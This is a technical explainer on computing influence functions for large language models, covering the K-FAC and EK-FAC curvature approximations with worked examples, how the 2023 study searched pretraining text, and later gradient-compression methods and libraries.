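To form the Kronecker product $\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S}$, we replace each entry $A_{ij}$ of $\mathbf{A}$ with the block $A_{ij}\mathbf{S}$. If $\mathbf{A}$ is $M\times M$ and $\mathbf{S}$ is $P\times P$, the product is therefore $MP\times MP$, the same size as the curvature matrix of a layer with $MP$ weights.

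K-FAC first sets to zero every entry of $\mathbf{G}$ that links weights in different layers. This leaves one square block per layer along the diagonal, and we can invert the blocks one at a time. According to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), the discarded entries measure how similarly two layers affect the model's outputs.

There is no reason to expect these entries, which link different layers, to be small. In a small digit classifier, Martens and Grosse found that removing them gave a poor approximation to the full matrix, but the *inverse* of the reduced matrix was reasonably close to the true inverse. They explain this with a result from linear regression: an entry of the inverse is large if one weight's gradient helps to predict another's when all the other gradients are already known. The most useful gradients tend to come from the same layer, followed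 by the layers directly above and below. Martens and Grosse also developed a more accurate version that keeps the links between neighbouring layers, but Grosse and colleagues used the simpler one.

Hong and colleagues cite work proving that the links between blocks become relatively weaker as the number of possible outputs grows. This is encouraging for language models, which have large vocabularies. However, the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, before any training, so it is only weak evidence about deep, trained networks.

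The second approximation concerns the block for a single layer:

$$\mathbf{G}_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^\top\otimes\mathcal{D}\mathbf{s}\,\mathcal{D}\mathbf{s}^\top\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{D}\mathbf{s}\,\mathcal{D}\mathbf{s}^\top\big]=\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S}.$$

The first equality is exact. The approximation then replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which would be correct if the layer's inputs were statistically independent of its output gradients. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and doubt that it would be exact under any realistic assumptions. The error would vanish if the inputs and gradients were jointly Gaussian, but Martens and Grosse knew of no reason to expect that.

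In return, the inverse becomes very simple. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so

$$(\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S})^{-1}\operatorname{vec}(\mathbf{V})=\operatorname{vec}\big(\mathbf{S}^{-1}\mathbf{V}\mathbf{A}^{-1}\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{V}$ is this layer's part of the query's gradient, in the same shape as $\mathbf{W}$, and $\operatorname{vec}$ stacks its columns. The computation doesn't require forming the large matrix $\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S}$.

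For example, a layer with 8,000 inputs and 32,000 outputs has 256 million weights. Its block of $\mathbf{G}$ has $6.6\times10^{16}$ entries, while $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ together have 1.1 billion. At $10^{18}$ operations a second, inverting the full block would take more than six months, while inverting $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ would take about 33 microseconds.

### An example in which K-FAC reverses the ranking

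A layer with two inputs and one output can show what can go wrong. Suppose the input is (1, 0) with probability 0.8 and (0, 1) with probability 0.2, and the squared output gradient is 1 for the first input and 9 for the second. The larger gradient means that the model's predictions are much more sensitive to the layer's output when the second input appears.

The exact curvature for the first weight is $0.8\times1=0.8$, and for the second weight it is $0.2\times9=1.8$. The two inputs never occur together, so the off-diagonal entries are zero:

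$$\mathbf{G}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0&1.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

For K-FAC, we average the inputs and the gradients separately. The input matrix $\mathbf{A}$ has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal. The average squared gradient is $\mathbf{S}=0.8\times1+0.2\times9=2.6$. Their product is

$$\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S}=\begin{pmatrix}2.08&0\\0&0.52\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second weight's true curvature is more than twice the first's, but K-FAC estimates it as a quarter of the first's. This is because K-FAC uses the average squared gradient, 2.6, for both inputs, which is far too high for the common input and far too low for the rare one.

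We can now score two training examples, with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), using a damping of 0.2. For the query, we use the gradient of the loss, which removes the minus sign from the influence formula, and set it to (1, 1).

| Curvature matrix | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1/(0.8 + 0.2) = 1.00 | 1/(1.8 + 0.2) = 0.50 |
| K-FAC | 1/(2.08 + 0.2) = 0.44 | 1/(0.52 + 0.2) = 1.39 |
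| EK-FAC | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The first example is twice as influential as the second, but K-FAC makes it appear less than a third as influential. A search for the most influential training text would therefore rank the wrong example first. Hong and colleagues describe this problem more generally, saying that K-FAC cannot represent input patterns that produce both high activations and large error signals.

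### Correcting the eigenvalues

EK-FAC gets the example right because it measures the curvature along each direction instead of inferring it from two averages. The directions themselves still come from K-FAC. We first decompose the two small matrices into eigenvectors and eigenvalues:

$$\mathbf{A}=\mathbf{Q}_A\boldsymbol{\Lambda}_A\mathbf{Q}_A^\top,\qquad \mathbf{S}=\mathbf{Q}_S\boldsymbol{\Lambda}_S\mathbf{Q}_S^\top.$$

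The columns of $\mathbf{Q}_A$ and $\mathbf{Q}_S$ are the eigenvectors, and $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}_S$ are diagonal matrices of eigenvalues. If we write $\mathbf{Q}=\mathbf{Q}_A\otimes\mathbf{Q}_S$, the K-FAC approximation becomes

$$\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S}=\mathbf{Q}\,(\boldsymbol{\Lambda}_A\otimes\boldsymbol{\Lambda}_S)\,\mathbf{Q}^\top.$$

Each column of $\mathbf{Q}$ is a direction in the layer's parameter space, formed from one eigenvector of $\mathbf{A}$ and one eigenvector of $\mathbf{S}$. K-FAC approximates the curvature along this direction as the product of the two corresponding eigenvalues. It therefore describes the curvatures of all $MP$ directions in a layer with only $M+P$ numbers.

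The true curvature along a direction is the average squared pseudo-gradient along it. There are only $MP$ of these values, as many as the layer has weights, so we can afford to measure and store every one. EK-FAC therefore replaces $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}_A\otimes\boldsymbol{\Lambda}_S$ with a diagonal matrix $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ whose entries are

$$\Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathcal{D}\theta_\ell\big)_i^2\Big],\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \mathbf{G}_\ell\approx\mathbf{Q}\boldsymbol{\Lambda}\mathbf{Q}^\top.$$

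In the example, the directions are the two weights. The average squared gradients along them are 0.8 and 1.8, so EK-FAC recovers the exact matrix.

The decomposition also makes damping easy. Adding $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue gives the inverse-Hessian-vector product

$$(\mathbf{G}_\ell+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\operatorname{vec}(\mathbf{V})\approx\operatorname{vec}\Big(\mathbf{Q}_S\Big[\big(\mathbf{Q}_S^\top\mathbf{V}\mathbf{Q}_A\big)\oslash\mathbf{E}\Big]\mathbf{Q}_A^\top\Big),$$

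where $\mathbf{E}$ contains the damped eigenvalues arranged in the shape of $\mathbf{W}$, and $\oslash$ means dividing entry by entry. In words, we rotate the gradient into the eigenvector directions, divide each coordinate by its damped curvature, and rotate back. (Grosse and colleagues have the transposes the other way round in two of their formulas, which don't match their own definition of the eigenvectors. Anyone implementing the method from their paper needs to correct this.)

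Damping is harder if we invert $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ directly, because $\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S}+\lambda\mathbf{I}$ is no longer a single Kronecker product. Martens and Grosse instead added a multiple of the identity to each small matrix before taking their Kronecker product. In the example, this would change the K-FAC curvatures to 3.61 and 1.43, compared with 2.28 and 0.72 when we add 0.2 to each eigenvalue. They found that their version often worked better for training, for reasons they called "somewhat mysterious", but it does not give the damped inverse that the influence formula requires.

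George and colleagues proved that EK-FAC's eigenvalues bring the approximation as close to $\mathbf{G}_\ell$ as possible for the given directions. They measured closeness by the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Rotating a matrix doesn't change this norm, so we can compare $\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{G}_\ell\mathbf{Q}$ with a diagonal matrix. The choice of diagonal matrix affects only the errors on the diagonal, which are all zero if its entries equal those of $\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{G}_\ell\mathbf{Q}$. These entries are the average squared gradients along the given directions, which EK-FAC uses as its eigenvalues. K-FAC uses the same directions with other eigenvalues, so its error is never smaller than EK-FAC's.

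This proof concerns the curvature matrix, but influence scores depend on its inverse. George and colleagues point out that approximating the matrix better doesn't guarantee a better approximation to the product of its inverse and a vector. An error of 0.1 in an eigenvalue adds the same amount to the Frobenius error whether the true value is 100 or 0.1, but it barely changes the reciprocal of 100 and can halve the reciprocal of 0.1. Damping reduces this problem, because errors much smaller than $\lambda$ hardly change the result.

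Their experiments tested EK-FAC only as an optimiser. It reduced the training loss faster per pass through the data than K-FAC did, for an autoencoder on handwritten digits and for two image classifiers. The gain in computing time was less consistent, and on one classifier K-FAC caught up when it used smaller batches.

### What happens when the directions are wrong

EK-FAC corrects the curvature along each direction but not the directions themselves. Suppose the layer's input is either (2, 1) or (2, −1), with equal probability, and the squared output gradients are 9 and 1 respectively. The exact curvature is

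$$\mathbf{G}=\tfrac12\cdot9\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\cdot1\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}20&8\\8&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two inputs are uncorrelated, so $\mathbf{A}$ is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1, and its eigenvectors point along the individual weights. The average squared gradient is 5, so K-FAC gives a diagonal matrix with entries 20 and 5. These are the correct values along those two directions, so EK-FAC gives the same matrix, and both leave out the off-diagonal 8s. If the query's gradient is (1, 0) and the training example's gradient is (0, 1), the exact score without damping is −0.22, but both approximations give zero.

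More data would not help, because the error comes from the form of the approximation. LiSSA doesn't have this limitation, and its answer keeps improving as it takes more steps. Wang and colleagues combined the two methods in an algorithm called ASTRA. Let $\hat{\mathbf{G}}$ be the EK-FAC approximation and $\tilde{\mathbf{G}}$ an estimate of the true Gauss-Newton Hessian from a random batch. To find the product for a gradient $\mathbf{v}$, ASTRA starts from $\mathbf{x}_0=\mathbf{0}$ and repeats

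$$\mathbf{x}_{k+1}=\mathbf{x}_k-\alpha\,(\hat{\mathbf{G}}+\tilde\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\Big[(\tilde{\mathbf{G}}+\lambda\mathbf{I})\,\mathbf{x}_k-\mathbf{v}\Big].$$

The expression in square brackets measures how far the current answer is from solving the true equation. With $\alpha=1$ and $\tilde\lambda=\lambda$, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. In the example above, the score is zero after one step and −0.08 after two, and after 20 steps it is within 0.003 of the correct value. Dividing by the approximate curvature also speeds up progress along the flat directions, and Wang and colleagues needed only hundreds of iterations in their experiments. But like LiSSA, ASTRA must run again for every new query, so it loses some of the advantage of computing the curvature only once.

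### Adapting the method to transformers

Each transformer block has an attention layer and an MLP layer. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the MLP weights and treated all other parameters as fixed, including those of the attention layers. They chose the MLP weights because these make up most of a transformer's parameters and because earlier research had found that factual knowledge is stored mainly there. The gradients still pass through the attention layers, so the scores reflect how attention moves information between tokens. But the scores leave out any effect a training sequence has by changing the attention weights, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they probably miss some influence as a result.

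A transformer also uses the same weights for every token in a sequence. The gradient for a layer is therefore a sum of outer products, one for each of the $T$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{D}\theta_\ell=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{a}_t\otimes\mathcal{D}\mathbf{s}_t.$$

The K-FAC derivation requires a single outer product, so it no longer applies directly. The curvature of the sum depends on how the tokens' contributions are related. For $T$ tokens, it is $T$ times the curvature of one token if the contributions are independent and average to zero, but $T^2$ times if they are identical. For a sequence of 512 tokens, these cases differ by a factor of 512.

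If all directions behaved alike, we could multiply the whole matrix by one number. But Grosse and colleagues expect large differences. Directions that concern a word's grammatical role may be almost independent from token to token, while those that concern the topic of a text should be correlated across the whole sequence. Convolutional and recurrent networks also reuse their weights, and the versions of K-FAC for these networks make extra statistical assumptions to handle it. Grosse and colleagues were not confident that similar assumptions would hold for transformers, so they let the eigenvalue correction do the work. The procedure for each model is as follows:

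1. Run the model on training text with sampled labels, and compute $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ as if all tokens were independent.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices.
3. Compute pseudo-gradients for whole sequences, with the contributions of all tokens added up. Rotate them into the eigenvector directions, and average their squares to get the eigenvalues.
4. Set the damping for each layer to 0.1 times the mean of its eigenvalues.

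Because step 3 uses the exact sum, the eigenvalues are unbiased estimates of the curvature along the chosen directions. The independence assumption affects only the choice of directions. That choice can still cause errors, because correlations between tokens may create curvature that doesn't align with the eigenvectors of $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$.

The damping rule in step 4 adapts to the scale of each layer and ensures that the inverse curvature multiplies no coordinate of the gradient by more than ten divided by the mean eigenvalue. If a few sharp directions account for most of a layer's curvature, the typical eigenvalue will be far below the mean, and damping will outweigh the curvature in most directions. The inverse then mainly shrinks the gradient along the sharp directions and treats the rest almost equally. In the PBRF, a different $\lambda$ for each layer means a different penalty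 for moving that layer's weights.

After this preparation, each query needs only matrix multiplications. For the layer with 8,000 inputs and 32,000 outputs, rotating the gradient and rotating it back takes about as much arithmetic as computing that layer's gradients on 52 training sequences. LiSSA can need thousands of times as much arithmetic.

### The cost in memory

EK-FAC has to store the two eigenvector matrices, with $M^2$ and $P^2$ entries, and the $MP$ eigenvalues. Relative to the layer's $MP$ weights, this comes to

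$$\frac{M^2+P^2+MP}{MP}=\frac{M}{P}+\frac{P}{M}+1.$$

The overhead is smallest when a layer has as many inputs as outputs, where EK-FAC stores three numbers per weight. Transformer MLPs typically expand each token's vector to four times its width with one weight matrix and shrink it back with another. For each of these matrices, EK-FAC stores $0.25+4+1=5.25$ numbers per weight, of which 4 are for the eigenvectors on the wide side.

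For their model with 52 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues reduced this by splitting $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ into two blocks each. They divided the layer's inputs into two halves and ignored all correlations between the halves, and they did the same with the output gradients. A matrix made of two half-width blocks has half as many entries to store. The number of eigenvalues stays the same, because there is still one for each weight. For a layer that is four times wider on one side, the storage per weight changes like this:

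| Stored quantity | Without splitting | With two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors, narrow side | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Eigenvectors, wide side | 4 | 2 |
| Eigenvalues | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5.25 | 3.125 |

Splitting a matrix into two half-width blocks halves the memory for the eigenvectors but reduces total memory by only about 40 per cent. It also cuts the time to find the eigenvectors to a quarter, since each block takes an eighth as long and there are two of them. Grosse and colleagues tested this on a smaller model with 810 million parameters, and the influence scores changed only slightly.

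If MLP weights make up two thirds of the 52 billion parameters, a typical share, EK-FAC has to store about 180 billion numbers without splitting and 108 billion with it. That is two to three and a half times the size of the model, but only about a ten-billionth of the size of the full curvature matrix for the same weights.

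## How is a pretraining corpus searched for influential text?

With EK-FAC, inverting the curvature takes little computation, so most of the computation goes into the gradients of the training text. Computing these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus was impractical, so Grosse and colleagues searched part of it and used each gradient for many queries. Later methods compress and store each training gradient so that it doesn't have to be recomputed for a new query.

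### The set-up of the 2023 study

Grosse and colleagues studied four transformer language models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. These research models were pretrained but not fine-tuned, and are distinct from the models behind Claude, Anthropic's commercial assistant.

Each query is a prompt with a completion. Some queries state simple facts, such as who the first President of the United States was, and others involve mathematics, code, translation or role-play. Many of the completions came from conversations with an AI assistant, a larger model that had also been fine-tuned. The scores therefore show which texts make a smaller, pretrained model more likely to produce the assistant's words, but they don't explain why the assistant itself produced them.

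For most of their results, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens, or about five billion tokens.

### From a query to a ranked list

The search has four steps:

1. Fit EK-FAC to the model, once for all queries.
2. Compute the query's gradient and multiply it by the damped inverse curvature (preconditioning), which gives $\mathbf{v}_q=(\hat{\mathbf{G}}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\nabla f(\theta^s)$.
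3. Compute the gradient of the loss on each candidate sequence $z_m$, and take its inner product with the preconditioned query gradient. The influence is $-\mathbf{v}_q^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^s)$.
4. Sort the sequences by influence.

Step 3 is the bottleneck. Computing a sequence's gradient takes nearly as much computation as training on it, so searching the whole corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining. The gradients are too large to save for the next query. If two thirds of the largest model's parameters are MLP weights, one gradient takes up about 70 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Grosse and colleagues note that loading such gradients from disk would be slower than computing them again.

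### Filtering by shared words

Their first remedy was to compute gradients only for sequences that share words with the query. They selected these with TF-IDF, a standard keyword-search technique that gives rare words more weight than common ones. In simplified form, their version gives a sequence $D$ the score

$$\text{score}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q,\;t\in D}\log\frac{C+1}{n_t+0.5},$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of the query $Q$ that also occur in $D$, $C$ is the number of sequences in the corpus, and $n_t$ is the number that contain token $t$. In a corpus of 10 million sequences, a shared token that occurs in half of them adds 0.7 to the score, while one that occurs in only 1,000 adds 9.2. Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query and computed influences only for those.

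This filter takes little compute, but it can hide the most interesting results. An English text and its French translation share few tokens, so with an English query the filter would probably discard the French text before its gradient is computed. The filter also makes queries hard to compare. If two queries have different influential texts, the model may have learned the two answers from different sources, or the filter may have selected different candidates.

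### Sharing each gradient among many queries

The second remedy, query batching, avoids this bias by scanning unfiltered text. A training sequence's gradient is the same for every query, so it can be computed once and reused for many queries if all the queries' preconditioned gradients fit in memory.

Grosse and colleagues compressed the preconditioned query gradients to fit them in memory. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. A short query's gradient is a sum of one outer product per token, so it has low rank. Preconditioning removes this guarantee because EK-FAC divides each rotated entry by a different eigenvalue, but replacing the preconditioned gradient with a rank-32 approximation still caused negligible error in the influence scores. For a layer with 8,000 inputs and 32,000 outputs, the approximation needs $32\times(8{,}000+32{,}000)=1.28$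 million numbers instead of 256 million.

Hundreds of queries fit in memory when each is stored at a two-hundredth of its original size. The researcher computes each training gradient once, takes its inner product with every stored query, and discards it. However, all the queries have to be ready before the scan begins, so a follow-up query requires another scan.

Grosse and colleagues used the TF-IDF results to decide how much unfiltered text to scan. They fitted a power law to the highest scores and extrapolated from it to estimate how many sequences they would need to find ten at least as influential as the filter's top ten. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries, and they scanned at least twice as many.

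This makes the scan competitive with the filter, but the scan can still miss the most influential texts in the corpus. Ten million sequences are about 0.5 per cent of a one-trillion-token corpus, so any particular text would have about a 1 in 200 chance of being scanned. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they found.

### Splitting a score by layer and token

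A single score for 512 tokens doesn't show which part of the text mattered. Fortunately, the score is a sum, and we can split it up. Let $\mathbf{v}_{q,\ell}$ be the part of the preconditioned query gradient that belongs to layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{r}_{\ell,t}$ the contribution of token $t$ to the training gradient in that layer. Then

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)\approx-\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\mathbf{v}_{q,\ell}^\top\,\mathbf{r}_{\ell,t}.$$

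Each term is the influence of one token through one layer. Adding up the terms for a layer or a token gives its share of the score. The score can be divided between layers this way only because EK-FAC ignores the curvature that links different layers. With the full curvature matrix, part of the score would come from pairs of layers and could not be assigned to either layer alone.

Grosse and colleagues display the token shares by colouring the text, and the colours are easy to misread. At each position, the model reads one token and predicts the next, so the gradient there comes mainly from the next token's loss. If a text containing "President George Washington" is influential because it trains the model to predict "George", the highlighted token is "President".

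A token's share also doesn't measure what would happen without that token. Attention carries information from earlier tokens into the position, and the gradient carries information back from the predictions that follow. If a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, the sentence's influence may be attributed to the full stop. Grosse and colleagues also tried estimating the effect of erasing a single token. They could easily erase it as a prediction target by dropping its term from the loss, but they found no satisfactory way to erase it as an input and settled for replacing its embedding (the vector that represents the token) with zeros. They mainly used the simpler split into token shares, which helped them locate the important part of a text, though they learned very little from the signs of individual tokens.

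### Results that depend on one or two tokens

Some sequences ranked high because of only a few tokens, and these often looked irrelevant to the query. Grosse and colleagues flagged them with a simple measure of concentration. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of token influences in a sequence, they computed

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{a}\|_2}{\|\mathbf{a}\|_1}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t|a_t|}$$

and marked the sequence as spurious if the result was above 2/3. The ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally, 0.58 for three, and 0.04 for all 512. The filter therefore catches only extreme cases.

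They were unsure whether these sequences score highly because of errors in the algorithm or because the sequences really influence the model in a way that people don't recognise. This uncertainty matters because, unless they say otherwise, the top sequence they show for a query is the highest-ranked one that passes the filter, so their examples make the rankings look more relevant than they are. For several queries, they also published summaries of the full lists with the sparse sequences marked.

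### Storing the training gradients after all

Query batching works well for a fixed list of questions, but less well for someone who wants to keep asking new ones. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, made the training gradients small enough to store. Their method, LoGra, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to far fewer numbers while roughly preserving inner products. This is called random projection. Applied directly to a model with 8 billion parameters, a projection to about 4,000 numbers would need a matrix of 128 terabytes. LoGra avoids this by projecting a layer's inputs and output gradients separately:

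$$\sum_t(\mathbf{P}_A\mathbf{a}_t)\otimes(\mathbf{P}_S\,\mathcal{D}\mathbf{s}_t).$$

The two projection matrices $\mathbf{P}_A$ and $\mathbf{P}_S$ need only about one gigabyte across the whole model, and the full gradient never has to be held in memory. LoGra also estimates and inverts the curvature in the smaller space, so it doesn't need EK-FAC.

Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one billion tokens of web text. On one A100 GPU, LoGra scored 79,004 pairs of queries and training sequences per second, compared with 12.2 for EK-FAC. They estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU hours to answer 256 queries. LoGra used 3.5 terabytes of disk space, compared with 89 gigabytes for EK-FAC.

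The 6,500-fold difference in speed exaggerates LoGra's advantage over the 2023 EK-FAC method, which processed only four queries at a time while LoGra processed 256. When both processed four, LoGra was about 130 times as fast. If rank-32 compression let all 256 queries share each training gradient without adding time, EK-FAC would need about 180 hours. LoGra first computes every training gradient to build its store, which takes about 59 hours at the reported speed. For a single batch of queries, LoGra is therefore only about three times as fast, excluding the time to fit EK-FAC. Its main advantage is with later batches, which each take less than two hours.

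Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used the same kind of projection to search an entire pretraining corpus. Their method, TrackStar, scored all 365 million passages of C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens, for an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on it. This was about 30 times as much text as the 2023 scan covered, but the model was much smaller. Storing 65,536 numbers per passage took 87 terabytes in total.

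TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length after correcting for curvature, so its score measures how well two gradients align rather than estimating a change in log-probability, as an influence function does. Without this scaling, long irrelevant passages often ranked highest because their gradients are large. TrackStar also reduces the weight of gradient directions that are common to all the queries in a task, such as those related to a question template's wording. The passages it found were more influential than those found by keyword search, but it was worse at finding passages that state the fact in question.

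### Does projection lose too much?

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues warned that "low-dimensional projections might not be effective" because multiplying by the inverse curvature makes most directions roughly equally important. A projection that keeps only a few directions would then lose most of the information.

Choe and colleagues, whose team included Grosse and Bae, offered a reason for optimism. On average, a direction with curvature $\lambda_i$ contributes to the influence in proportion to

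$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda}.$$

Without damping, this equals 1 for every direction, which is the assumption behind the warning. With damping, it is 0.91 for a direction whose curvature is ten times $\lambda$, but 0.01 for one whose curvature is a hundredth of $\lambda$. Damping already suppresses the flat directions, so a projection can discard them with little effect. This is a reason to keep the sharpest directions, but LoGra's experiments on large models used random ones. Choe and colleagues had tried choosing directions with K-FAC, but on GPT-2 this worked less well than random projection.

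Li, Le and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *LoRIF*. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) five times on each of 100 random halves of a dataset. They measured the rank correlation between the models' actual performance on a query and the performance predicted from the influence scores. Their method, LoRIF, projects gradients as LoGra does but stores each projected gradient as a low-rank matrix. It also keeps only the main directions of the curvature matrix, which would otherwise not fit in memory. The table shows how accuracy depends on the number of dimensions left after projection. The times are for 487 queries and exclude preparation.

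| Method | Dimensions kept | Correlation with retraining | Storage (GiB) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | all | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF without low-rank storage | 1/16 | 0.388 | 2,298 | 26 minutes |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 1/16 | 0.343 | 511 | 4.8 minutes |
| LoGra | 1/64 | 0.312 | 575 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoGra | 1/256 | 0.214 | 144 | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/16 | 0.207 | 16.6 | 26 seconds |
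| LoGra | 1/1,024 | 0.137 | 35.9 | 16 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 1/64 | 0.058 | 575 | 3.5 minutes |

Projection can nearly match EK-FAC, but only if it keeps about a sixteenth of the dimensions, which is still a large number. If it keeps a thousandth, it loses about two thirds of the correlation. TrackStar's results are consistent with this. Accuracy had begun to level off at 65,536 dimensions for models with 154 million and one billion parameters, but it was still rising for the model with 8 billion. So the warning was largely right about random projections, although even a low-dimensional one can be much better than ignoring the curvature.

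LoRIF's low-rank storage makes larger projections practical. Li and colleagues applied it to models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Retraining these models repeatedly was impractical, so they took one training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more likely the model's answer became. On the larger model, the increase was 2.2 times as large with LoRIF's examples as with LoGra's, and LoRIF used about a quarter less storage. But these searches covered only fine-tuning data, with 3.8 million examples for the larger model. Building the store for those examples took 200 hours on two H200 GPUs.

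### One bit per direction

Choosing the directions well reduces the loss considerably. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) start with the EK-FAC directions that have the largest eigenvalues, about 262,000 in each weight matrix of their larger models. They then use the gradients of 10,000 training examples to find the combinations of these directions along which the gradients vary most. For each training gradient, they store only the sign of its coordinate along each combination and one average magnitude per weight matrix. For example, the coordinates 0.9, −1.1 and 1.0 become plus, minus, plus and a magnitude of 1.0. They keep the query's exact coordinates.

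Storing signs frees space to keep more directions. In retraining tests on GPT-2, the method was more accurate with 96 kilobytes per example than LoGra, LoRIF and another compression method with 1,536 kilobytes. With 384 kilobytes, it came close to K-FAC with uncompressed gradients of 162 megabytes. These results are evidence against a broad reading of the 2023 warning, because a small set of directions could not do this well if all directions mattered equally.

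Heo and colleagues tested how closely the compressed scores reproduce EK-FAC's ranking on four larger, fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method used less than 16 kilobytes per example and was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. Agreement with EK-FAC is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy, since on GPT-2 the methods that agreed more with EK-FAC also tended to predict retraining better. But this test can't detect errors in EK-FAC itself. Each ranking also contained only 1,000 examples, and picking out the top 20 from 1,000 is much easier than from a corpus of billions.

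With 2,048 directions per weight matrix, a training example for the largest model takes up 115.6 kilobytes, compared with 62.4 gigabytes for the full gradient. The matrices that define the directions, which all examples share, take up another 481 gigabytes. Adding an example takes 0.247 seconds on one B200 GPU. At that rate, storing the 10 million sequences of the 2023 scan would take about 1.2 terabytes for the examples and 29 days on one GPU. A corpus of one trillion tokens would need about 226 terabytes and 15 GPU-years. Storage is no longer the main obstacle, but building the store still requires computing every gradient once.

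### Software

Researchers can now use existing tools instead of building their own. Heo and colleagues fitted EK-FAC with Kronfluence, an open-source library, and Choe and colleagues released LogIX, which adds gradient storage to existing training code. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library from the research group EleutherAI that stores gradients on disk and can spread the work over several machines. The library includes the first open-source version of TrackStar. It also includes MAGIC and SOURCE, two methods that take the course of training into account. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents another library for attribution in large language models.

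Even with these tools, searching a whole corpus remains computationally demanding for many groups. *Under the Influence* used Bergson to study GPT-2-type models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, but scored a sample of about 5 million sentences instead of the full corpus to save computation.

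## How accurate are the estimates, and which approximation costs most?

In tests against the PBRF, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster, but the largest model in those tests had 810 million parameters. K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues usually cause the largest error in the curvature, and EK-FAC corrects them, but other steps often cause more error in the influence scores.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, lists seven approximations behind its scores. They are the linear approximation to the PBRF, the separation of layers, the assumed independence of inputs and gradients, the sampled labels, the splitting of large matrices into blocks, the compression of query gradients, and the omission of the fine-tuning stage's curvature. The 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues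 tested the splitting and the compression separately, but it tested most of the others only in combination and did not cover fine-tuning. The 2024 paper therefore overstates the evidence when it says that the 2023 study verified and justified all seven.

### The 2023 validation

Grosse and colleagues chose the PBRF as their reference because retraining required too much compute and because influence functions do not closely approximate its results anyway. They began with five small tasks: two regression datasets (concrete strength and building energy use), MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They used a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and networks with two hidden layers for the other four.

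For each task, they picked a test example at random and used its loss as the behaviour to explain. They estimated the influence of 500 random training examples, found the PBRF by running the Adam optimiser until it converged, and computed the Pearson correlation between the influence estimates and the PBRF. They repeated this for 10 test examples and averaged the correlations.

On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA had similar correlations, both higher than the gradient dot product's. EK-FAC computed the influences for all 10 test examples orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even including the time to fit EK-FAC.

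An estimate that matches LiSSA may still be inexact, because LiSSA may not have converged. Grosse and colleagues ran it for as many steps as there were training examples. Wang and colleagues show that stopping LiSSA after $J$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping, where $\alpha$ is the scaling factor. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 5,000 steps, the extra damping is 0.02, which is 20 times the curvature in a direction with curvature 0.001.

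Grosse and colleagues then repeated the test on their 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, including a request to consent to being shut down and a sentence about how economists measure inflation. The methods ranked in the same order, but the reference they were compared against was itself approximate. Computing the PBRF of a large model means solving a noisy optimisation problem, and they could not be confident of solving it accurately, so they settled for a large number of Adam steps. They did not run this test on their models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters, which produced most of the study's interesting results.

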